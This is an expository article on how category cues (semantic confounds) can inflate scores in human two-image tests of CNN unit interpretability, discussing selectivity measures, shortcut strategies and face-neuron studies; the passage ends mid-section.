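# Semantic confounds in human tests of neuron interpretability

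## The two-image test and what its score is meant to show

Researchers who study neuron interpretability want to know whether people can tell what a single part of an artificial neural network responds to. For networks that process images, they often test this by showing participants some images that excite the part strongly and some that excite it weakly, then asking which of two new images also excites it strongly. If most participants choose correctly, the researchers count the part as interpretable. A semantic confound arises when the two sets of images also show different kinds of things, such as fish in one and monkeys in the other. A participant can then correctly pick the new picture of a fish without noticing what it is about the fish that excites that part of the network.

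*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment of this kind. It used Inception V1, a convolutional neural network (CNN) that classifies images and is also known as GoogLeNet. In one of many similar trials, participants saw nine photographs on one side of a screen, nine on the other, and two in the middle. The side panels differed most clearly in stripe direction, which was horizontal in one and vertical in the other. Participants had to click the middle photograph that belonged with the panel of strongly exciting photographs, and eight of ten got it right. Almost all later tests of this sort derive from this experiment.

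### Units, activations and labelled photographs

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. In each layer, small filters pass over the whole image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with one number for each position. The unit under study is usually one feature map, which many authors also call a channel or a neuron. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given image, and the visual feature is whatever pattern in the image raises that number, such as a texture, a shape or part of an object.

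Some units respond to more than one visual feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in Inception V1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They found no subtle property that the three share. They call such units polysemantic and attribute them to the network spreading a feature over many neurons, presumably to fit more features into a limited number of neurons.

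If that is right, it may be better to study directions in a layer's activation space, where a direction is a weighted combination of several neurons. One way to find such directions is to collect the layer's activations for many images in a large table and factorise it, which means approximating it by the product of two smaller tables. One table holds a short list of directions, called the dictionary, and the other records how much of each direction every image contains. An experimenter can test each direction in the dictionary, called a dictionary element, exactly as one tests a neuron, by showing the images that activate it most and least.

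The images come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that most vision research uses. It has 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million photographs for training and 50,000 for validation (50 per class). Each photograph has one class label, whatever else it shows. Some classes are fine-grained. For example, 120 of them are dog breeds, so 6,000 of the validation photographs are of dogs.

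Each ImageNet class corresponds to an entry in WordNet, a lexical database of English. WordNet's basic entries are sets of synonyms, or synsets, each standing for one concept (Miller, 1995). Links connect a synset to the broader one above it, such as sugar maple to maple, maple to tree, and tree to plant. A noun synset usually has only one broader synset directly above it, so the nouns form a hierarchy. Every ImageNet photograph therefore has a place in this hierarchy as well as a label, and an experimenter can ask how closely related the contents of two photographs are.

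### How a trial is made

Borowski and colleagues wanted to test whether feature visualization, a popular way of explaining units, works, rather than to grade the units themselves. In feature visualization, a program adjusts the pixels of an artificial image, without starting from a photograph, to maximize a unit's activation. The resulting pictures are striking, but nobody had measured whether they help a person predict what an intermediate unit will do. The researchers compared them with ordinary photographs that strongly activate the same unit, which they had intended as a simple baseline.

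For every feature map they first needed one number per photograph. They resized each of the 50,000 validation photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped out the central 224 by 224, ran it through the network and averaged the feature map over all its positions:

a(x) = (1 / HW) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(x)

Here Aᵢⱼ(x) is the value of the map at row i and column j for photograph x, and H and W are the height and width of the map. The average discards location, and the participant gets no hint of where in a photograph the response occurred. A pattern that fills the picture counts for more than the same pattern in one corner. The values come from before the network's next step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so activations could be negative, and they were for the photographs at the bottom of the ranking. The minimally activating panel in these experiments therefore shows pictures that push the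 unit down, which makes a stronger contrast than pictures that merely lack the feature.

They then ranked the photographs by a(x) and kept the two ends. A participant needs ten photographs from each end, nine as reference images and one as a query. They wanted twenty different sets of ten so that the results would not depend on particular pictures. They planned to take the 200 most extreme photographs at each end, split them into ten bins of twenty, shuffle each bin, and put one photograph from every bin into each set. A coding error, which they disclose, reduced the 200 to 110. The minimally activating query still always came from the 20 lowest photographs. The maximally activating query came from ranks 91 to 110 at the top, a little less extreme than planned but still within the top quarter of one per cent. Since each class has only 50 validation photographs, the 110 at each end must come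 from at least three classes.

In each trial, the two panels of nine images were at the sides of the screen and the two queries were in the centre. Participants had to choose one query, with no "don't know" option and no time limit. They clicked a number from 1 to 3 next to the chosen picture to record both their choice and their confidence. Lay participants were told that the panels held a computer program's "favorite" and "non-favorite" images, and were asked which of the two central images would be another favourite.

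After every answer, a green frame marked the correct query. Lay participants in particular said afterwards that this feedback helped them learn new strategies. Such feedback shows which choice was right but not why, so it will reinforce any strategy that works, including one that has little to do with the visual feature.

The real trials were mixed with catch trials, in which one of the reference images reappeared as a query and the answer was obvious. Participants missed 2 of 180 catch trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second. This is good evidence only that they were paying attention, since anyone can pass a catch trial by spotting the duplicate.

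Borowski and colleagues deliberately used extreme photographs so that participants would perform as well as possible and their accuracy would approximate an upper bound on how helpful the reference images are. They warned that a less favourable design, with queries of less extreme activation, might give different results. For any one unit, the trials use at most 220 of the 50,000 photographs. High accuracy means that people can tell the top of the ranking from the bottom, but it does not measure how well they could predict the unit's response to the other 49,780.

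### What the participants achieved

The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 feature maps from nine layers. Of these, 36 were chosen at random and the other nine because they looked interpretable. Every participant was tested on each feature map under three conditions, with new queries each time: photographs as references, synthetic images as references, and no references.

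| References shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Photographs (natural images) | 92% (± 2) |
| Synthetic images | 82% (± 4) |
| None | close to 50% |

The margins are two standard errors, and guessing would give 50%. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and on the trials they got right they answered about 3.7 seconds faster than with synthetic images. A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 feature maps, also varied the number of reference images and whether the minimally activating ones appeared. When the panels were complete, participants scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. The 13 laypeople did about as well as the ten experts. In the first experiment, the hand-picked feature maps were only slightly easier than the random ones, and the difference was too small to be reliable for either kind of reference image on its own.

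The baseline photographs beat the synthetic images. This surprised the researchers, especially because the synthetic images produce activations roughly ten times as high. They considered the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the queries are also photographs, and replied that people want to understand how units behave on natural images. That is a reasonable defence of the task, but it doesn't explain where the ten-point advantage comes from. A reference photograph shares more with a query photograph than the visual feature. Both have the same kinds of backgrounds, lighting and whole objects, whereas a synthetic image may show only the feature itself. Some of the advantage could come from those other resemblances, and the experiment was not designed to measure how much.

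The figures are also weak evidence about any one unit, although the averages over units are reliable. Each feature map in the first experiment received only ten answers per condition, and the paper describes the data for single maps as noisy. In the striped trial, eight of ten participants were right, but ten people guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in twenty. If participants guessed on all 45 feature maps, about two or three maps would reach eight correct answers.

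### What the trials without references rule out

The condition without reference images tests whether participants can find the right query without learning anything about the unit. If photographs with high activations tended to be busier or more colourful than those with low ones, whatever the unit, someone who always clicked the busier picture would beat chance, and their success would be wrongly attributed to the reference images. Accuracy without references is close to 50%, so the two queries alone do not give the answer away, at least on average over the 45 feature maps. The information that raises accuracy to 92% must therefore come from the reference panels.

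The same reasoning appears in a more general form in a recent survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference between two probabilities:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

By this measure, the photographs add about 42 percentage points and the synthetic images about 32. The measure subtracts what participants could do with the queries alone and counts all the rest as the effect of the explanation.

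A panel of nine photographs shows the visual feature along with everything else the photographs share. If they are all of fish, participants can pick up on "fish" as easily as "scales", and probably sooner. Removing the panels removes both kinds of information, so the comparison cannot show which one people were using. Testing that would require panels that keep the category and lose the feature, or the reverse, and the 2020 experiments had neither. Near-chance accuracy without references therefore doesn't establish whether participants reached 92% by working out what the unit responds to or by working out what sort of thing was in the pictures.

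### From accuracy to understanding

Borowski and colleagues concluded that people learn more about a unit from photographs than from synthetic images. They stated that the task measures informativeness in one specific way and does not support judgments about other uses, such as comparing different networks. Later authors went further and treated accuracy on the task as a measure of a property of the unit. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) argues that nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for a concept like "interpretable", so it is better to be pragmatic and ask what people can do with the unit. Its measure is the percentage of participants who select the correct query. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) applied the test to nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*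 and called the share of correct answers the "interpretability score".

The inference has three steps. A participant who picks the right query has predicted how the unit responds to a photograph that was not among the examples. To predict it, the participant must have formed some idea, from the reference images, of what activates the unit. So if nearly everyone picks correctly, people understand the unit. The first step is true by construction, and it is the method's strength, because it replaces a researcher's impression that a unit "looks like a dog detector" with a prediction that can fail. The step from the second to the third is weak, because the two query images come from opposite ends of a ranking, and many wrong ideas about what activates the unit would still lead a participant to the right choice.

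In *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), Julien Colin and colleagues used the same kind of trial to compare neurons with dictionary elements, but they consider the test only "a loose proxy of interpretability". It directly measures visual coherence, meaning how consistent a set of images looks, which lets a person recognise another member of the set. One reason they give for their caution is that learning to understand a complex visual pattern usually takes practice with feedback, which a score based on a single trial can hardly capture. The other is evidence that the perceptual similarity of the images in a trial accurately predicts participants' answers. If similarity is enough to explain the answers, participants need not have understood why the images belong together or been able to explain it.

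A comment in the earlier paper supports this reading. After going through the trials one feature map at a time, Borowski and colleagues wrote that they were often surprised that participants had found the correct image, and that the reasons were unclear to them. If the people who designed the test could not see what a panel had in common, it is more likely that participants matched pictures by overall look than that they understood the unit.

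A defender of the stronger reading can argue that reliably predicting a unit is enough to count as understanding it, even if the participant cannot put that understanding into words. This argument would be stronger if the predictions covered ordinary photographs as well as extreme ones. The weaker reading fits the evidence better. Under that reading, high scores need careful interpretation, but low scores are still informative. When people cannot find the tenth member of a set, the images that most activate the unit have no shared look that a newcomer can pick up, as one would expect if the set mixed cat faces with the fronts of cars.

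Even visual similarity among the images doesn't show which feature the unit responds to. Nine photographs of fish look alike whether the unit responds to scales, fins or the water around them, and a tenth fish would fit the panel equally well in all three cases.

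## How category knowledge can produce the right answer

A participant who sees nine photographs of fish can use the category as a shortcut only if the photographs at the other end of the ranking show something else. Whether they do depends on how closely the unit's activations follow the categories in the dataset. Researchers were already measuring this before the first two-image test.

### The class selectivity index

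Networks that learn to classify images contain some neurons that activate most strongly for Labrador retrievers, to take an example from Meta AI (2020). Such a neuron is a class-selective unit: it responds much more to images of one or a few classes than to the rest. The usual index of class selectivity comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who modelled it on indices from neuroscience. They averaged each feature map over its positions, as Borowski and colleagues later did, and then averaged the results over all the test images in each class. The index compares the class with the highest average to all the others:

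class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its preferred class, and μ_rest is its mean activation for the remaining classes. Suppose a unit averages 3.0 on photographs of goldfish and 0.5 on the other classes. Its index is (3.0 − 0.5) / (3.0 + 0.5), or about 0.71. A unit with the same average for every class would score 0, and a unit that responded to only one class would score 1.

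This range holds only if activations are never negative. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) compute the index after the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the index misses the negative activations at the bottom of Borowski and colleagues' ranking.

The index is also an imperfect measure of what a participant can exploit, because it is computed over ImageNet's classes and people think in broader ones. Suppose a unit averages 3.0 on each of the 120 dog breeds and 0.5 on the other 880 classes. With one breed as the top class, the other 119 raise the mean of the remaining classes to about 0.80, which lowers the index to 0.58. The unit scores as less selective than the goldfish unit, yet a participant would spot "dog" at least as easily as "goldfish".

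The index also compares averages, whereas a trial uses only images at the extremes of activation. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) computed several measures of selectivity for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Of the 2,239 units they examined in one late layer, 1,487 had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had more than nine-tenths of their 60 most activating images in a single class. So a high index does not guarantee that the images in a panel come from one class.

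One unit in the previous layer did produce such a panel, with Monarch butterflies in 59 of its top 60 images. Those 59 were only about 5% of the Monarchs in the dataset, and another 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Any nine reference images from its top 60 would show at least eight butterflies, whether or not the unit deserves the name "butterfly detector".

### Why later layers sort images by category

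The output layer of a classifier has one unit for each class, and training pushes that unit to respond only to its own class. Leavitt and Morcos left this layer out of their analysis because it is class-selective by definition. The layers just before it must give the output units values that distinguish the classes, so training tends to make those layers selective too.

Early layers are under less of this pressure, and their units also receive too little of the image to recognise an object. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) analyses VGG-M, a network in which a first-layer unit covers a patch of 7 by 7 pixels and a fifth-layer unit covers 139 by 139. The larger patch can hold a dog's face, but the smaller one can hold little more than an edge or a colour, which occur in photographs of almost anything.

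Rafegas and colleagues counted how many classes appear among the 100 images that most activate each unit, a measure closer to what a participant sees than the usual index. A hundred images picked at random from 1,000 equally common classes would cover about 95 of them. The researchers found essentially no class selectivity in the shallow layers, with rare exceptions such as a digital-clock unit in the second layer. In the third layer, about 5% of units were quite selective. In the fifth, the top 100 images came from fewer than 40 classes for more than half of the units, and from fewer than 20 for a fifth of them.

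Other methods give similar results. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* reports that the usual index rises with depth in networks for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. *Network Dissection* (2017) compared units with a list of human-labelled concepts and found mostly colours and textures in the first two layers of AlexNet, with more objects and parts in the fifth. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) measured how well whole layers, rather than single units, separate classes. With depth, images of the same class should cluster more tightly, while the clusters stay as far apart or move further apart. The measured separation did improve steadily with depth, at least on simple datasets such as handwritten digits.

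A network can learn categories that its training labels do not name. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) examined a network that had learned to classify scenes, such as ski resorts, without any object labels. Units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, up from 28 in the layer two before it. A participant could use the presence of a bed as a shortcut just as well as an official class label.

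Selectivity tends to increase with depth, but there are exceptions. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) measured selectivity across ResNet-50, a 50-layer network whose layers form four large modules. Selectivity increased with depth inside the last two modules, stayed about level in the second, and decreased in the first. Switching off the most selective units harmed accuracy more than switching off random ones only in the last module, which fits the idea that the final layers supply the class information.

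A network also does not need all the selectivity it learns. Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity during training and cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 in a smaller network, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Morcos and colleagues found much lower selectivity in networks trained with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. So two networks can classify equally well but differ in how much their units' top images reveal through category alone.

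### From fish scales to "fish or dog?"

*Local vs distributed representations* gives the example of a unit that responds to fish scales. The photographs ranked highest for this unit show many scales, and nearly all are of fish. The photographs ranked lowest show no scales and come from other classes, such as dogs. This contrast between fish and other classes arises unintentionally, because scales and fish occur together in the dataset and the experimenter uses the entire dataset to cover as many kinds of image as possible.

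The two queries come from the same ends of the ranking as the panels, so they differ in the same way, with a fish in one and a dog in the other. A participant who only checks which query shows a fish answers correctly and gets the same credit as one who noticed the scales.

### Category matching and elimination

The participant in this example can reach the answer in two ways. In category matching, they see that the maximally activating panel shows fish and choose the query that is also a fish. In elimination, they see that the minimally activating panel shows dogs, reject the dog, and choose the other query. Matching requires a recognisable category in the maximally activating panel, while elimination requires one only in the minimally activating panel. Elimination works because there are only two queries and exactly one is correct. If each panel shows a single category, both methods lead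 to the same choice, so researchers cannot tell from that choice which method the participant used.

People probably find it easy to match images by category. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), raters voted on whether a short phrase described the image patches that most activated a unit. Agreement was highest for units in the last convolutional layer, where objects and parts are common. Lower-level units, especially those for textures, were harder to label. This is only indirect evidence that people think of "fish" more readily than the pattern on the fish, because the task used words and the two-image test does not.

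Matching by category may also explain some of the advantage that photographs had over synthetic images in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers panels of synthetic images for AlexNet units and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers answered yes for fewer than 5% of the units tested in two hidden layers, compared with 59% of units in the output layer. Photographs nearly always show something nameable, but if synthetic images for hidden units seldom do, participants have little to match by category. Gale and colleagues used a different network and a different method of generating images from Borowski and colleagues, so this explanation is plausible but has not been measured.

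Elimination is the more troubling route, because it can succeed when the participant has no idea what activates the neuron. *Local vs distributed representations* includes an example trial for a ResNet-50 neuron in which the minimally activating panel shows monkeys. It is hard to say what the maximally activating images have in common, but anyone can see that the neuron doesn't detect monkeys and reject the query image with a monkey. The instructions asked participants to find the query that shared visual elements with the maximally activating panel, but nothing stopped them from using the minimally activating panel instead.

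*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives a second example, a trial from the experiments of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. The minimally activating panel shows corn, which the participant can rule out at a glance, while the pattern in the maximally activating images is again difficult to name. The same weakness thus appears in stimuli that two different teams prepared. Both trials are hand-picked illustrations, so they show only that elimination can be enough. A later control provides evidence that people actually use it. When Colin and colleagues replaced the maximally activating images with uninformative ones, participants still beat chance.

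A participant who learns that monkeys leave a neuron inactive, or push its activation down, has learned something true about it, but only a little. The neuron could still respond to scales, wheels, stripes, the colour red or almost any other visual feature, so this knowledge would not help the participant predict its response to two photographs without monkeys.

The sampling in *Local vs distributed representations* may have made elimination easier. The nine maximally activating images came from the top 150, and the nine minimally activating ones came from the bottom 20. Each class has only 50 validation photographs, so the top 150 must span at least three classes, while a single class can fill the bottom 20. In the practice trials, the left-hand panel mixed images with no common pattern, so participants could succeed only by attending to the right-hand panel, which showed features such as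 checkerboards, rough fur or the colour magenta. This did not prepare them for the real trials, where the left-hand panel could be the more uniform of the two.

### How much a shortcut can add

A simple model illustrates how these routes affect a score. The numbers in it are invented. With probability q, the participant sees the visual feature and answers correctly. If they do not see it, the category cue settles the trial correctly with probability s, whether through matching or elimination. If the cue does not settle it either, they guess and are right half the time. This gives

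accuracy = q + (1 − q) · [s + (1 − s)/2] = q + (1 − q)(1 + s)/2

If participants see a unit's feature in 40% of trials (q = 0.4) and guess in the rest, their accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. If category knowledge gives them the answer in 20% of the remaining trials (s = 0.2), accuracy rises to 76%, and at s = 0.5 it reaches 85%, although participants understand the unit equally well in all three cases.

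| Chance of seeing the feature | No category cue (s = 0) | Weak cue (s = 0.2) | Strong cue (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| q = 0.4 | 70% | 76% | 85% |
| q = 0.8 | 90% | 92% | 95% |

The cue adds (1 − q)s/2 to the score, so it raises accuracy most for the units participants understand least and narrows the gap between clear and obscure units. Going from q = 0 to q = 0.8 raises accuracy by 40 points without a cue but by only 20 points with the strong cue. A single score is not enough to work out q and s. An accuracy of 85% could mean that participants saw the feature in 70% of trials and had no cue, or that they never saw it and the cue gave them the right answer in 70% of trials.

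The model treats q and s as independent, but they may not be in real participants. Someone who settles on "fish" within a second may never look for scales, so a strong cue could lower q. But nine fish side by side could make the scales easier to notice, which would raise q. Feedback after each answer might also raise s as a session goes on.

Another simplification is that the cue never points to the wrong query. If it does so with probability m, the participant who misses the feature answers correctly with probability (1 + s − m)/2, so a cue that misleads as often as it helps adds nothing on average.

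### When category is little help

For units that respond to simple colours or edges, a query's label reveals little about where it stands in the ranking. Photographs with a lot of blue, for example, may show birds, boats or swimming pools. Rafegas and colleagues classed 40% of units in the first layer of VGG-M and 30% in the second as colour-selective. Accidental category matches are also common. Dogs make up 12% of the validation photographs, and if category had no bearing on a unit's ranking, about two-thirds of nine-image panels would contain at least one dog. A participant who tries to place a dog by category would therefore often find dogs on both sides.

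Matching by category can give the wrong answer when the visual feature is part of the background. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and most of its maximally activating images show dogs on lawns. If the correct query image is a cow in a meadow and the other is a dog on a sofa, a participant who matches by category instead of noticing the grass will wrongly pick the dog.

Polysemantic units weaken matching for a different reason. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Its maximally activating images would mix animals with vehicles, so a query image of a car would match only some of them. Elimination can still work on such a unit, because the images at the bottom of the ranking may all be of one kind. Participants could then score well even though the maximally activating images share no single pattern.

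The cue also disappears when both panels show the same category. If a unit separates long-haired dogs from short-haired ones and every image in the trial is of a dog, the participant has to look at the coat. The WordNet control is meant to produce trials like this, and accuracy fell sharply when it was used for neurons in the last block of ResNet-50.

Even without a category difference, participants can sometimes answer by elimination, because the images in a panel may share a colour or texture. If the minimally activating images are all green and only one query is green, a participant can reject that query without recognising anything in the picture. Rafegas and colleagues found that about 20% of units were colour-selective even in the deeper layers, so panels may differ in colour there as well as in the early layers.

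Whether this elimination counts as a shortcut depends on the unit. In Borowski and colleagues' striped trial, a participant who rejected the query with the wrong stripe direction was using the property that distinguished the panels. But if a unit responds to a curved outline and its minimally activating images happen to be green, a participant can reject the green query without learning anything about the curve.

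## When category is the right description of a unit and when it is not

If a unit detects fish, then "fish" correctly describes what activates it, and a participant who gives that answer has fully understood the unit. Category is a confound only when that answer misses something about what activates the unit.

This is the strongest objection to the idea of a semantic confound, but it justifies only category matching. Even if every unit in a network coded a category, participants could answer correctly by elimination without being able to name the category.

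### Three units that prefer fish

Imagine a fish unit, a scale unit and a water unit. For all three, the maximally activating panel shows nine scaly fish in clear blue water, and the minimally activating panel shows dogs indoors. The scale unit responds to the pattern of scales, the water unit to large areas of blue water, and the fish unit to the category fish. Because the network's only input is pixels, the fish unit must also respond to visual features, but it responds to many of them, such as fins, tails, gills and body outline, none of which is essential. A fish that lacks one of these features still activates the unit, while any one of them on another object has little effect.

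A goldfish in a blue tank would be the right answer for all three units. To separate them, an experimenter needs pictures in which fish, scales and water come apart:

| New image | Fish unit | Scale unit | Water unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaly snake on sand | low | high | low |
| Catfish, which has no scales, on a wooden deck | high | low | low |
| Empty swimming pool | low | low | high |

The description "fish" predicts all three of the fish unit's responses. It predicts only one of the scale unit's responses, the one to the pool, and only one of the water unit's, the one to the snake.

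Knowing the category counts as understanding a unit if the unit's response depends on the category itself. A fish unit, for example, should respond strongly to a fish that lacks its usual features or surroundings, and weakly to those features or surroundings when there is no fish. The category also has to be the right size. If only goldfish activate the unit, "fish" and "animal" are both too broad, yet either label would let a participant correctly choose a goldfish over a truck. When these conditions fail, participants can use the category to answer correctly on the images in the trial without understanding the unit.

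"Fish" is a good enough description of the scale unit for predicting responses to typical photographs of fish and dogs, where scales and fish nearly always occur together. But it does not help explain why the network responds oddly to a reptile. This problem may not be visible in the panels, because snakes could activate the scale unit quite strongly and still rank below the 150 photographs from which Colin and colleagues drew their maximally activating images.

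### Selective responses without category coding

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether category is the right description of a neuron, because they too infer what a neuron codes from the kinds of picture that excite it. Kreiman (2019) used artificial networks in *What do neurons really want?* to argue that a stronger response to one category than to another does not establish that a neuron codes the category.

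The main example is a small network with three convolutional layers and six output units, trained to recognise biological cells, Labradors, fire ants, sports cars, roses and ice. It labelled 78% of new images correctly, where guessing would give about 17%. Kreiman then showed it human faces and houses, which it had not been trained to recognise. A linear classifier that read only the six output values told faces from houses 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

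The sports-car unit was the most useful output for separating faces from houses. Its mean activation was 0.47 for faces and −1.54 for houses, so a researcher who tested it only on those two categories might well have called it a face unit, but its mean for sports cars was 4.59. The Labradors' faces do not explain the result, since the sports-car unit separated faces from houses better than the Labrador unit did. A classifier using a second network, which had learned only to tell desks from fried rice, still separated faces from houses with 73% accuracy.

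The two-image test is less prone to this mistake because it ranks photographs from 1,000 classes, so sports cars would appear at the top of the sports-car unit's ranking. However, this protection depends on the dataset, and one in which scales nearly always appear with fish helps little with the scale unit.

Kreiman also examined AlexNet's output unit for Labradors. Feature visualization produced a picture that activated this unit more than any of 1,846 photographs of Labradors. The picture resembles blurred, distorted patches of Labradors. The picture produced for the desk unit looks even less like a desk than this one looks like a Labrador.

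On this view, a neuron would show evidence of encoding meaning if it responded alike to a tennis ball and a tennis racket, which look different, and differently to a tennis ball and a lemon, which look alike. Kreiman defines abstract semantic encoding as whatever the standard image-recognition networks cannot account for. No unit inside such a network could meet that definition, so it is too strict for judging the two-image test. A participant who answers "fish" only expects pictures of fish to activate the unit, and Kreiman accepts that units can have category preferences in this weaker, visual sense. The sports-car unit is still a problem, because "face" would be a wrong description of it in either sense.

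### Face neurons and pictures that do not look like faces

The best-known category-selective cells in the brain are the face neurons of the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the monkey visual system. For a long time, there was good support for describing these cells by category. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, a review that favours this description, cites many studies in which face cells responded to a variety of faces, including plastic ones, but hardly responded to textures, gratings, coloured bars or models of snakes, spiders and food. However, the stimuli were chosen in advance, so these studies could rule out only the alternatives they included.

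Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, searched for images that excite face neurons instead of choosing them in advance. The search started from noise. In each round, an image-generating network drew a batch of pictures, the experimenters recorded how strongly a neuron fired to each, and a genetic algorithm kept the best ones and varied them for the next round. The algorithm used only the neuron's firing rate to guide the search. The evolved pictures excited face neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired at 26 spikes per second above its background rate for human faces and at 64 above it for its evolved images.

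The main analysis used 39 images evolved for face neurons and 47 evolved for neurons that responded less to faces than to objects. To sort the neurons, the researchers used an index with the same form as the class selectivity index, with faces as one group and objects as the other. They then ran six online experiments, in which people described each image in one word, picked a category for it, matched it to photographs, clicked on its "mouth", judged whether it contained a face, and rated its "faceness" from 1 to 5. Nobody told the participants what counted as a face. These are the average results of the last two experiments:

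| Images | "There is a face" | Faceness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn with the image generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for nonface neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The redrawn faces control for the generator's style. The generator cannot produce realistic photographs, and this alone could have lowered the ratings. People still recognised most of the redrawn faces, so style explains only part of the gap.

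The images evolved for face neurons looked slightly more like faces than those evolved for other neurons. When "face" was one of five options, people chose it 44% of the time for the face-neuron images, 27% for the other evolved images, and 97% for real face photographs. Bardon and colleagues concluded that face neurons respond to visual features that are common in faces but also occur elsewhere, which makes these neurons more like the scale unit than the fish unit.

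Ordinary photographs would not have revealed this. Across natural images, the firing rates of face neurons correlated with faceness ratings at 0.44 on average. Even among pictures of objects, the more face-selective neurons tended to fire more for the more face-like ones. A participant who answered "face" in a two-image trial would usually have been right.

The obvious weakness is that the neurons belonged to monkeys and the raters were human. This matters because the most common one-word description of the images evolved for face neurons was "monkey" (14%), while "face" made up only 4%, so a monkey might see another monkey's face in them. However, human raters gave photographs of monkey faces at least 3 out of 5 for faceness, about twice the rating of the evolved images. The researchers also acknowledge that single neurons might code features while a whole population codes the category.

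Other experiments on face neurons resemble the scale and water examples. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* used photographs of objects in which people see a face. The cells' preference for these pictures came mostly from the quarters of the image that held the "eyes", which on their own are just object parts, such as egg yolks. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face-selective neurons in two macaques responded to the place above a body where a face would normally be, even when something else was there. That looks like the water unit, with the body as the telltale surroundings. But it could also mean that the neurons respond to a face the brain has inferred, which would favour the category reading.

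### A butterfly detector by some measures

In an artificial network, an experimenter can check a category description against every photograph in the dataset. Gale and colleagues recorded activations for the 721,536 training photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Their Monarch unit is an excellent butterfly detector by some measures and a poor one by others:

| Measure | Monarch unit |
|---|---|
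| Monarchs among the 60 most activating photographs | 98% |
| Class selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Share of all Monarchs that fall in those 60 | 5% |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Non-Monarchs among photographs above that threshold | over 99% |

Informedness measures how well a cut-off on the unit's activation separates a class from everything else. For Monarchs, it is the share of Monarch photographs above the cut-off plus the share of other photographs below it, minus 1. The researchers used the cut-off that gave the highest informedness.

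Two of these figures look worse for the unit than they are. Sixty places can hold at most 60 of the 1,241 Monarchs, so that share cannot exceed about 5%. Monarchs also make up fewer than one in 500 of the photographs. A cut-off that wrongly admitted a tenth of the other photographs would let in about 72,000, which would far outnumber the Monarchs however well the unit responded to Monarchs.

Other results are harder to reconcile with describing this unit by its category. AlexNet correctly classified the 72 Monarchs that did not activate the unit, so it can recognise a Monarch without it. Gale and colleagues also measured the share of a class's photographs that activate a unit more than every photograph from outside the class. The highest share was 8%, for another Monarch unit. One odd photograph from outside the class can greatly lower this share, but the results were similar when they tolerated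 5% of outsiders. They concluded that the Monarch unit responds to unknown features that occur more often in Monarchs than in other classes.

"Monarch detector" accurately describes this unit's top-ranked images, which are the only ones a maximally activating panel shows. But someone relying on that description could not tell which of two Monarchs activates the unit more. A trial pairing a Monarch from the top 60 with one of the 72 that have zero activation would test whether they had noticed anything beyond the species.

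The opposite mismatch also occurs. Gale and colleagues examined the GoogLeNet unit that an automatic labelling method had matched best to buses. Its mean activation was 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for other images, but the 60 photographs that activated it most included no buses. In AlexNet, people agreed that the synthetic images for one hidden unit showed dogs. The photograph that activated the unit most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

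Category describes units much better in the output layer than in the hidden layers. When people agreed on a name for an output unit's synthetic images, the name matched the class of the most activating photograph 95% of the time, compared with 34% and 23% in the two hidden layers tested. A participant who relies on category is therefore likely to be right about output units, but in hidden layers the description needs checking for each unit.

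Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that striking pictures can make people feel they understand a neuron whether or not the pictures represent what it does. They ask researchers to use such impressions to form hypotheses that could be proven false. "This unit detects Monarchs" meets this standard because anyone can look for Monarchs that don't activate the unit.

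### Where verbal descriptions succeed

Words can still be useful for describing neurons. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, covers 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate one. The researchers screened 1.2 million photographs using "digital twins", networks trained to predict the firing of each recorded neuron.

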